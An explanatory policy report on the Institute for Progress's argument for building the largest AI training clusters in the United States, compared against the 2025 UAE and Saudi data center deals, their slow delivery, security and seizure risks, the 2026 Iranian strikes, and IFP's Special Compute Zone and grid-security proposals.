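# The Institute for Progress on keeping AI computing power in the United States and on the Gulf data center deals

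## What is the Institute for Progress, and what did the 2025 Gulf deals promise?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a non-partisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on innovation policy. Its stated purpose is to accelerate and shape scientific, technological and industrial progress (Institute for Progress, 2025). Since 2024 it has campaigned for the United States to host the largest AI data centers and build them much faster.

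During President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia announced agreements with the US government and American companies to build very large AI data centers in the two countries. The Emirati campus is to reach 5 gigawatts, the same figure IFP had named a year earlier as its goal for clusters in the United States.

Tim Fist, IFP's Director of Emerging Technology Policy, is the main author of that campaign. According to his IFP author page, Fist is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Before moving into policy, he was head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, and a machine learning engineer at the software company Eliiza. He and his colleague Arnab Datta wrote the policy parts of IFP's founding series on the subject, and Brian Potter wrote the part on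 building an AI data center. Georgia Adamson, a technology fellow, has spoken publicly about the Gulf.

### Compute, and who controls it

Compute is the processing power that AI companies use to train models and run them for customers. It comes from specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's, which are housed by the thousands in data centers. A training cluster is a large group of these chips that work together on one model. *Compute in America* (2024), the series that opened the Institute for Progress' campaign, says these clusters keep growing because the most capable models need more and more computation. According to the series, the computation behind such models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and the leading models of 2024 had used about a million times as much as GPT-1 did in 2018.

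Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) point out in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that training can cost billions of dollars, while the finished weights fit into a few terabytes, which makes them comparatively easy to steal. This is why people who would otherwise care only about a data center's size also care about its security.

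The industry measures the size of data centers by the electricity they draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2024, IFP still described a typical AI data center as drawing tens of megawatts, as much as a city of 100,000 people. *UAE chip deal* (Combs 2025) quotes an estimate by Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or up to 500,000 per gigawatt. Mohammed Soliman used the same rate in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute. The rate is rough because newer chips tend to draw more power.

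"Compute sovereignty", a country's control over the compute it depends on, can mean at least three things. The first is location, with the chips on the country's territory, under its laws and within reach of its police. The second is ownership, which determines who may sell or move the chips. The third is operation, since the company that runs a data center decides who gets an account and can cut a customer off. A country often has some of these without the others. For example, an American cloud company may run American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati company may own chips in Texas.

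IFP mostly uses the word "sovereignty" to describe the worries of foreign buyers. In IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, published in March 2026, sovereignty is what foreign governments want when they hesitate to depend on American suppliers. A footnote divides the idea into jurisdiction over the data center, the nationality of the cloud provider and, for some, the nationality of the chip vendor. IFP tends to describe its own aim with phrases such as building "at home" and American "leadership".

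### The announcements of May 2025

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have capped AI chip exports to most of them. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule just before Trump's Gulf visit, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). But older rules still required a US government export license for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

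The Emirati plan was the larger one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the start of work on the first 1 GW of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cover 10 square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved the compute for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft) and other cloud providers they approve. They presented the site mainly as a way to serve customers within 2,000 miles, an area with nearly half of the world's population. Patel and colleagues expected it to also host training clusters, which are the focus of IFP's campaign.

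The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after the American data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), puts its cost at $30 billion. As its part of the deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to the same report.

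According to a widely repeated figure from press reports, the UAE would get 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. It is unclear whether this is a guaranteed quota, as Patel and colleagues call it, or a cap, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* calls it. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that many chips would fill one gigawatt of the campus a year and the whole campus in five years. The Just Security article notes that Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, then the world's largest AI cluster, had 200,000 high-end chips.

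If the split holds, the campus would be abroad but run mostly by American companies. The Saudi plan relies more on a domestic owner, HUMAIN, the AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up that same month. Patel and colleagues list HUMAIN's first commitments: up to 500 MW of systems from the American chipmaker AMD, worth about $10 billion, and another 500 MW from Nvidia, over five years, starting with an order for 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These commitments were part of a $600 billion package that also included $20 billion from the Saudi developer DataVolt for data centers in the United States.

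HUMAIN's targets have since grown. In November 2025, the company said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk announced a 500 MW data center with HUMAIN for his company xAI, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. By September 2026, HUMAIN's plans had passed 6 GW, the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in Arabic.

### From announcement to running chips

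Writing about export deals in general, the Institute for Progress argues that announced gigawatts are "meaningless if the infrastructure never becomes operational", and proposes that the government compare the capacity companies deliver with the capacity they planned. By that measure, the Gulf deals have delivered little so far.

Licensing was the first thing to delay the deals. Soon after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, people close to the talks told Reuters that the campus deal was far from concluded because of security concerns (*US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, The New Arab). It was not until November 19, 2025 that the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security estimates that this is enough for a data center of about 100 MW in each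 country. The 35,000 chips are about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 would get under the reported quota, and less than 6% of the 600,000 that HUMAIN said it wanted.

Deliveries came later still, and the accounts of them give few details. HUMAIN had at least some of its chips by December 2025. Adamson said at a conference in early May 2026 that none of G42's chips had arrived, and Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached the company by July. Both may be right, if the batch arrived between those dates. In July, the Commerce Department eased its export rules for the UAE, which removed most of the licensing obstacle for G42 but did not help HUMAIN.

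The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE have been due in 2026 since at least the end of 2025, when Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025) described the opening as on schedule. The date has not officially changed, but as far as the public record shows, the 200 MW are not yet running. On November 17, 2026, a newswire item, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described them as "supposed to be live this year". Satellite images suggest that construction is going ahead. It is less certain that the other 4 GW will be built as originally planned. After Iranian strikes on data centers in the region, officials are likely to spread the later phases over several sites, according to The Straits Times's sources, although G42 says that work is progressing as planned.

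Saudi Arabia promised less at first but has made more progress. AMD chips are live at HUMAIN and serving customers, as Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September, and the partners plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027. HUMAIN and DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October HUMAIN added a plan with Nvidia for 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The plan's first stage is due in the last quarter of 2026 and the large deployments from mid-2027. Even if these three projects don't overlap, they total at most 434 MW, about 7% of HUMAIN's 6 GW.

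| | UAE (G42 and partners) | Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, with Stargate UAE as the first 1 GW | about 1 GW in May 2025; over 6 GW by September 2026 |
| Authorised, November 2025 | up to 35,000 GB300 chips | up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
| Delivered | a "first batch" by July 2026 | some Nvidia chips by December 2025; AMD chips by September 2026 |
| Running | first 200 MW still awaited in mid-November 2026 | AMD systems serving customers |

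### What IFP has written, and what it has said about the Gulf

IFP's work on compute began a year before the Gulf deals and has since moved from construction towards chips and exports. These are the texts that matter most here, with the dates that the Institute for Progress gives in its publication list and on Fist's author page:

- June 10, 2024: *Compute in America*, the introduction to the series
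- October 23, 2024: *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, by Fist and Datta
- February 3, 2025: *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook*, on building gigawatt-scale clusters quickly
- March 17, 2025: *An Action Plan for American Leadership in AI*, twelve recommendations to the White House
- April 15, 2025: *The H20 Problem*, on gaps in the export controls against China
- October 25 and December 7, 2025: two reports on whether to sell Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips to China
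- March 2, 2026: *America's AI Exports Program*, a revised version of comments that IFP sent to the Commerce Department in December 2025
- March 27, 2026: *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?*
- June 4, 2026: *A Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*
- August 6, 2026: *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*
- October 19, 2026: *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*

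None of these is a report on the Gulf deals, but the 2024 series mentions Saudi and Emirati sovereign wealth funds investing in data centers as one sign that American leadership in AI "is not guaranteed".

IFP and its staff have directly addressed the deals at least twice since May 2025. In the exports paper, which came first, IFP cites the deals as proof that Washington can strike ambitious agreements abroad. But it says Washington cannot copy them widely, because they took a year of high-level work with the UAE and involved a few rich countries with favorable regulation. IFP also advises against spending the export program's scarce money in the Gulf, where American companies are already expanding fast. It does call American consolidation there "important", which suggests it does not oppose the deals.

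The second was Adamson's appearance at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's May 2026 conference. In *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*, Bhakta (2026) reports Adamson saying that the Gulf has capital and energy to offer, that Iran had targeted data centers there, and that the slow flow of chips to G42 "shows a certain level of hesitancy" in Washington. In the remarks Bhakta quotes, Adamson did not say whether she shares the government's doubts.

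IFP has commented on how the deals came about, how slowly they have moved and whether they need subsidies. It has not published a judgement on whether the United States should have agreed to a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Readers have to infer its view from its general case for building at home, most of which Fist and Datta made before the deals existed.

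## Why does IFP want the largest AI clusters on US soil, and does the argument hold for the Gulf?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) gave its fullest answer in its February 2025 playbook, three months before the Gulf deals. IFP expects companies to put the data centers that serve models near users, while training clusters can go wherever there is enough electricity. Companies have to train a model before anyone can use it, so IFP concludes that the country best at building training clusters will have "outsized influence over AI more broadly".

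IFP's other arguments are about what the United States gains from having those clusters at home. American intelligence agencies have more resources and expertise than their foreign counterparts, and they can respond to attacks on US soil. IFP therefore thinks thieves are less likely to try to steal a model there, and less likely to succeed. The government can also oversee how companies develop powerful models and keep those models away from people who would misuse them. American companies also capture the economic value of leading the field.

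IFP's main evidence for the current American lead is that American companies developed about 70% of the models since 2020 that used more compute than any model before them. But this figure classifies models by developer, regardless of where the chips were, so a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would count as American.

In April 2025, five weeks before the deals, Fist (2025) told a congressional committee that without enough power at home, American companies might have to develop their models abroad, "subject to foreign regulations and security risks", or not develop them at all.

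### Why the Gulf can build quickly

Fist took the Gulf seriously as a competitor. In late 2024, he told the AI newsletter Transformer that the United States could probably build only a few 5 GW data centers by 2030, even with the government's help. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia had a record of building power plants fast, and Fist expected them to be "very good at building the next ten plants" because of their experience, supply chains, natural resources and lighter permitting.

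Cheap electricity saves a data center company little. The Institute for Progress estimates that a data center with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years. The electricity for each chip cost about $550 a year, or 5% of that. Delays matter more, because a company earns nothing from expensive chips while they wait for a power plant. The Gulf's main advantage is therefore that it can supply power sooner.

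That advantage has limits. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full Abu Dhabi campus could consume a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE now uses. The country can hardly supply that from spare capacity, so it will have to build those next ten plants or their equivalent.

### Will the Gulf sites train models or serve them?

If the Gulf sites only serve users, IFP's argument about training gives little reason to object to them. IFP expects companies to build such sites near their customers.

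Most descriptions of Stargate UAE fit this. OpenAI says in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that its tools will support Emirati government, energy, healthcare, education and transport, and that the UAE will make ChatGPT available nationwide. According to Fast Company Middle East, the partners also advertise "low-latency inference", which means running a trained model to answer requests with little delay. Soliman (2026) estimates in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that a signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from South Asia to the Gulf and back, compared with 150 to 200 for the US East Coast.

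But nobody has ruled out training. OpenAI describes the wider Stargate program as "frontier-scale compute capacity", and a Trump administration official said the G42 deal could put the most powerful training facility of 2029 in the UAE, according to Just Security. The same chips can train and run models, so the number of chips is a better guide than the stated purpose.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, suggest thresholds measured in H100 equivalents. If the aim is to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States, they consider tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 within two years would put Gulf companies on track for data centers on the scale of the world's leading ones. More than a million by 2027, all for one company, could be enough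 for the world's largest training cluster.

At their rate of about 2.5 H100s per GB200, the GB300's predecessor, the 35,000 chips that Washington authorised for G42 in November 2025 equal almost 90,000 H100s. That is well below the level that worried them, but the plans go far beyond it. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, projects about 253,000 H100 equivalents for the first 200 MW, in December 2026, and about 2 million for the full gigawatt, in January 2028. For comparison, xAI's 2025 plans for its Tennessee site come to about 2.5 million at the same conversion rate. If Stargate UAE is finished as planned, it will be big enough to train a leading model, though it may never do so.

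### How much does location protect?

The playbook itself contains the main objection to its security argument. The Institute for Progress concedes that American AI companies and data center operators are "still ill-equipped" to protect their best models against sophisticated attackers. The companies are in a race, and one that spent enough to keep out China's top state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. Hackers could therefore still steal model weights from a cluster in Texas. IFP would require companies to improve their security in return for faster access to power.

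Location probably matters too. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that companies building abroad should expect it to be "significantly harder" to secure their weights. Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, said one reason is that American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in another country.

This concern extends to sites that only serve users, because a chip can't run a model without its weights. If OpenAI serves a model from Abu Dhabi, a copy of the weights has to be there. For this reason Patel and colleagues, who support the deals, want Emirati data centers to have the same safeguards as American ones. A training site exposes more because it also holds unreleased models. IFP's security argument is therefore broader than its argument about training, and it applies to the Gulf whether companies use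 the chips to train models or to serve them.

Oversight depends more on who operates the data center. Pilz pointed out that the host country has more say over safety rules, copyright and who may use the chips. Yacoubian and Zabin give an example in *If Compute is the New Oil*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies shortly before the Iran war. Abu Dhabi's digital platform for government services uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, but the emirate already decides how to govern it. The US government still has authority over the American companies and the supply of new chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think US officials should worry less when an American company is "ultimately on the hook", although it would remain unclear which country has the final word.

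IFP's economic argument is its weakest objection to the Gulf deals. The gain it describes goes to American companies, which would also profit in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia sells the chips, and American cloud companies are to get most of them. The United States would lose some construction work, tax revenue and investment in power plants, but these are worth less than the "immense value" IFP has in mind. The objection is stronger where the foreign partner owns the hardware, as HUMAIN does in Saudi Arabia. It may also apply to Stargate UAE, since Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips there and OpenAI will use them.

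### What could a host government do with the chips?

Other analysts have described the risks in more detail than IFP, and their most common worry is diversion. Pilz told Transformer that Gulf countries could smuggle chips to China, rent them to Chinese customers over the internet, or train models and send those to China. Patel and colleagues call the fear of smuggling "overplayed", because American companies and partners close to them would run most of the compute. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that someone could simply visit and count the server racks. A count would reveal missing chips but not who was logging in to the remaining ones.

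A host could also use the data centers to pressure Washington without interfering with the chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told CNN that a large amount of American compute in the region could give Gulf governments "some significant degree of leverage" over US companies and US foreign policy, as Gunia reports in *Will ‘massive’ Gulf deals cement the US lead in the race*. If those governments thought Washington had broken its side of a deal, they might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or try to seize the chips, according to Just Security.

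Building in the United States would not remove all of this leverage, because some of it comes from investment. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI in November 2026 (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A government that helps finance an American AI company has some influence over it wherever the company's chips are.

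In the most extreme case, the host could seize the chips and gain a large amount of compute for its own models or armed forces. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that even tens of thousands of chips are enough for nuclear weapons modeling and sophisticated intelligence work. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer runs nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips. If the seized servers were running an American model, the host might also get the model's weights, unless the operator had encrypted them or managed to wipe them. Just Security considers it a particular danger that a single national project could take over every chip on the Abu Dhabi campus, above all if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented space.

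Several things would limit the gain from seizing a cluster. AI chips need replacing after three to five years, and Washington could refuse to license new ones. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that nationalising separate data centers and combining them into one cluster would not be straightforward, and that many of these countries are short of AI talent. Software updates and spare parts come largely from the same American suppliers, so a seized cluster would probably become harder to run long before the chips wore out. The UAE would also risk its American investments and its relationship with the United States, whose troops help to defend it.

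This makes seizure not worth it in an ordinary commercial dispute. The deterrent is weaker if AI becomes so powerful that two or three years of extra compute seem worth almost any loss. Just Security mentions this case, in which a Gulf government comes to see AI as too important to leave under others' control. IFP's concern about who hosts the largest clusters would also matter most in this case.

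### The strikes of March 2026

IFP's early writing on security was mostly about theft, but the first serious damage to American data centers in the Gulf came from drones. After US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 2, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to the equipment. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, which cites Reuters, this was the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center.

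Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The strikes knocked out two of AWS's three zones in the UAE at the same time, so the standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Banking, payments and consumer services went down, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, Joseph Farsakh writes in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Later in March, drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain a second time. AWS's services in the region were still not back to normal in September, according to The Straits Times.

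Iran then threatened Stargate UAE. It had already published a list of 29 technology sites it considered legitimate targets, including facilities of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. In April, the Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of the Abu Dhabi site if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, as reported in The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

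Soliman argues that the Gulf can defend its data centers. By his figures, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and about 95% did no damage on the ground. The remaining 5% is about 400 impacts, and far fewer disabled most of AWS's UAE region. Official accounts may also understate the damage. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of drone strikes.

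A large AI cluster is also hard to replace. AWS could move some of its customers' work to other regions, but OpenAI would struggle to find a spare gigawatt of chips elsewhere. Emirati officials seem to have drawn similar conclusions. Besides spreading the later phases over several sites, they are considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains, according to The Straits Times's sources. Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy but would not necessarily prevent training there, since IFP expects a 5 GW cluster to span several data centers.

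Investors have mostly stayed. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* describes no large-scale retreat as of mid-2026. Brookfield, a large asset manager, confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and in September HUMAIN was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November. The large American cloud companies have been more cautious. In May, Soliman found that most of them were silent about their plans and some were waiting to see how the war would end. Gulf governments often provide the capital for these projects, so continued construction is weaker evidence of private confidence than it looks.

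The strikes are a stronger reason to build in the United States than anything in the playbook's discussion of theft, because a data center in Abu Dhabi would still be close to Iran even if the company improved its cybersecurity.

### The case for building in the Gulf anyway

Supporters of the deals often agree that American sites would be better but doubt that the United States can build enough of them in time. The economist Tyler Cowen takes this view in Marginal Revolution's *The most important decision of the Trump administration?*, where he blames local opponents of construction for the slow pace. Cowen writes that he would probably do the deals if he were president, but that he has "very little confidence in anyone's judgments here", including his own. He also asks who would really have final control of the data centers, including the power to shut them down.

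Patel and colleagues are more confident. They argue that American data centers are running into the limits of the grid, so Gulf sites add to the compute that American companies can use. The deals would also bring Gulf money into data centers in the United States. IFP agrees with them about the power shortage, which is the reason for its campaign.

Whether the Gulf sites add to total compute depends on which is scarcer, power or chips. If American companies have chips they cannot power at home, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is extra. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips, any sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to American sites. In its playbook, the Institute for Progress called both power and AI hardware scarce, which does not settle the question. Even if the compute is extra, it comes with the risks of theft, pressure and attack.

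The other main defense of the deals is that rejecting the Gulf states would, as Sacks wrote in May 2025, "drive them into China's arms". At the time, China had little to offer them. Just Security cites estimates that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips in 2025, fewer than China itself needed and fewer than the 500,000 better Nvidia chips the UAE was reportedly going to get each year. Huawei's first announced deployment abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. Patel and colleagues accept that Huawei had no capacity to spare, but see this as a reason to win over the region before that changes. This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't require China to be a serious supplier already.

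The war has made the Gulf's future alignment harder to predict. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said of American technology that "we are not hedging". But Farsakh reports that advisers in the region now ask whether their closeness to the United States protected them or made them a target. He writes that AWS's infrastructure in the region was processing targeting data for US military operations while also hosting Gulf banks. He expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington, but thinks they are unlikely to redirect their technology investments.

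Just Security also warns that access to Gulf power could make American companies less eager to lobby Washington for faster permits and better energy policy. That would weaken IFP's plan, which depends on those companies wanting such changes badly enough to accept stricter security in exchange.

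## How would IFP get the clusters built in the United States?

IFP bases its campaign on a forecast that AI companies will soon need far more electricity than the American grid can supply. In October 2024, Fist and Datta estimated that AI data centers worldwide would draw about 130 GW more in 2030 than in 2024. IFP compares this increase to adding another Japan to the world's power consumption, since Japan's power plants produced 115 GW on average in 2023.

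Later estimates are in the same range as IFP's forecast for 2030. Epoch AI expects AI data centers to draw more than 100 GW worldwide by then, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Epoch's figure is total demand, while IFP's is an increase, so IFP's forecast may be a little high. In January 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW in ten years, as IFP (2026) notes in *A Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*. That was much more growth than NERC had forecast a year earlier.

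Utilities' waiting lists overstate how much power new data centers will need. In February 2026, Dominion had about 70 GW of large connection requests, nearly three times its record demand of 24 GW. Industry insiders say that two-thirds of data center requests "vanish" once developers have to pay for them, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Even the remaining third would roughly equal Dominion's record.

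### Why power is slow to arrive

AI chips are so expensive that companies want to run them day and night. The playbook therefore calls for firm power, meaning electricity available around the clock, and describes the lack of it as the greatest obstacle to multi-gigawatt clusters.

Each way of getting power has its own delay. A new transmission line takes ten years on average. Companies can build a gas plant next to the data center in as little as three years, but only if they can get the turbines, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Datta said on a Lawfare podcast in March 2025 that building up a nuclear supply chain could take a decade. IFP is more hopeful about advanced geothermal power, which would need about 1,500 wells for 5 GW. Companies drilled far more wells than that in each major American shale region over five years. But when IFP made this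 calculation, nobody had shown that the technology worked at that scale.

Permits can add years to any of these. In a talk on the playbook, Datta went further and said the main barrier was permitting delays caused by the risk of lawsuits, not the availability of energy. One example was the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line, which took about a decade to approve. The two diagnoses are compatible, since the United States has plenty of gas and underground heat, but companies can't quickly turn them into electricity. A faster permit doesn't help a company still waiting for a turbine, so permitting reform can only be part of the solution.

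### What a delay costs

IFP bases its claim that speed matters more than cheap power on its example of an H100 chip, for which electricity costs only about 5% as much per year as the data center itself. The chip draws up to 700 watts. IFP assumes that it runs at 80% of that and adds 25% for cooling and other overheads, which brings the average to 700 watts, or 6,132 kilowatt-hours a year. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $552 a year.

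Even free electricity would therefore save only about $2,200 per chip over the four years IFP expects a chip to last. A company would lose about as much if its $45,000 investment per chip sat idle for ten weeks.

The example somewhat overstates the cost of waiting, because companies usually install the chips last and don't have all that money tied up during a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a more complete model, which also counts lost revenue, taxes and construction costs. It covers a 100 MW data center in each of ten countries over twelve years. An American site of that size is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and these changes would reduce its value the most:

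| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

This supports IFP, though by a smaller margin than in the H100 example. A year's delay costs about 25% more than a doubling of electricity prices.

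The Gulf's lead in speed was also small. Before accounting for the Iran war, the model estimates that getting from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. It also estimates that an Emirati site is worth 3.5% more than an American one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute this difference largely to speed, but by their own figures the two-month lead accounts for only about a third of it. Taxes, construction costs and other factors presumably explain the rest.

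The war could easily reverse the ranking. In their short-war scenario, projects in the UAE take six months longer, construction costs, excluding computer equipment, rise 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE then falls 1.7% behind the United States. For a longer war, they assume a one-year delay, a 20% rise in those construction costs, and insurance at 1% a year, which leaves the UAE 7.8% behind and in sixth place. They stress that good data on the war's effects is scarce.

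A 100 MW site is also a poor guide to how long the 5 GW clusters IFP wants would take, because they are fifty times larger. On-site gas turbines have kept American projects fast, but they work best for a few hundred megawatts. The model's timelines also leave out early planning and land permits, which are among the delays IFP wants to shorten. The 24-month figure therefore doesn't show that the United States could build a 5 GW cluster nearly as fast as the UAE.

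### The Special Compute Zone bargain

IFP's main proposal is the Special Compute Zone, a region where the federal government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. In return, the companies would have to protect their models much better. In February 2025, IFP proposed that a government "czar" coordinate the work.

Training clusters don't have to be near users, so the government could choose sites where building is easiest. IFP suggests federal land, existing nuclear sites, areas suited to geothermal power, and coal plants that are about to close and already have grid connections. Its example is Hanford in Washington State, a former plutonium site with a working nuclear power station. Amazon and its partners reportedly plan to build small reactors nearby.

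IFP would then have the government use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. Under one part of the act, the president could make manufacturers fill orders for data center turbines and transformers before other orders. This would get equipment to the zones sooner but make other customers wait longer, at least until factories expanded.

Another part lets the government lend money "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thinks agencies might use this phrase to shorten or waive environmental reviews, and even to override state and local zoning. It concedes that this would break with current practice, because projects under the act have had to go through environmental reviews, which federal regulations require. This part of the plan seems the most likely to be challenged in court, although IFP expects judges to defer to the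 government on national security.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires these reviews when a project uses federal land or money. IFP also proposes a more modest change, which is to use "categorical exclusions" for early steps such as design and buying materials. These exclusions exempt types of activity that have little effect on the environment. Other environmental laws, including the Clean Water Act, would still apply.

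These exclusions matter for financing too. The Energy Department can't pay out certain loans until the full review is complete, so the developer of a small reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars first. With the exclusions, the department could release the money as the project reached milestones. Technology companies could share the risk, but most only promise to buy the electricity once a plant is running. In early 2025, IFP knew of only one large cloud company, Amazon, that had invested upfront in a new kind of power plant.

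In exchange for this help, companies would have to secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP names several federal standards as a starting point, including the Pentagon's strictest cybersecurity certification for contractors, but says they are not enough. Intelligence agencies and the military would help by vetting staff, testing defenses and sharing warnings.

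IFP wants this exchange to change the incentives in the race between AI companies. If companies got electricity sooner by spending on security, that spending could put them ahead of their rivals instead of behind.

### From protecting models to protecting the grid

In February 2025, no company could have fully met the security side of this bargain. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an August 2025 essay in an IFP collection, says that no existing facility could make full use of the most advanced AI and also defend it against the most capable states. Security Level 5 is the top level of a scale from a RAND report and means protection against such states.

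The essay proposes a two- to three-year government program to develop better hardware, software, staff screening, buildings and shared services such as test attacks. The government would first build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale secure data centers, owned by the government, would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Using the new security tools could be mandatory, rewarded or voluntary. This is looser than the playbook, which made security a condition of help. The aim is to have the tools ready without slowing the industry.

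IFP raised the bargain again in its advice to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid. In October 2025, FERC had published 14 principles for connecting data centers and other very large users. IFP supported most of them, especially a faster connection process for data centers that agree to draw less from the grid when demand peaks.

IFP's *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (March 2026) cites a Camus Energy study of six possible sites in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, to show how much time the fast lane could save. The study found that a 500 MW data center with its own backup capacity could be fully running in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection. It would need its own power for only 40 to 70 hours a year. IFP thus relaxed its earlier insistence on firm power. The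 chips would still run around the clock, but the grid would not have to supply them at every hour.

IFP wanted FERC to open the fast lane only to data centers with strong security. A hacker who controlled a data center could use it to destabilize the grid, because it can drop or add gigawatts in a fraction of a second, while an aluminum smelter takes time to change how much power it draws. In July 2024, an ordinary fault on a transmission line caused data centers to drop about 1,500 MW at once. By June 2026, IFP thought the matter had become urgent because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws.

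NERC was working on mandatory standards, but IFP did not expect them to take effect before 2028. In the meantime, it asked FERC to require measures including separate networks for computing and power controls, strict limits on remote access, physical protection for substations, and outside inspections.

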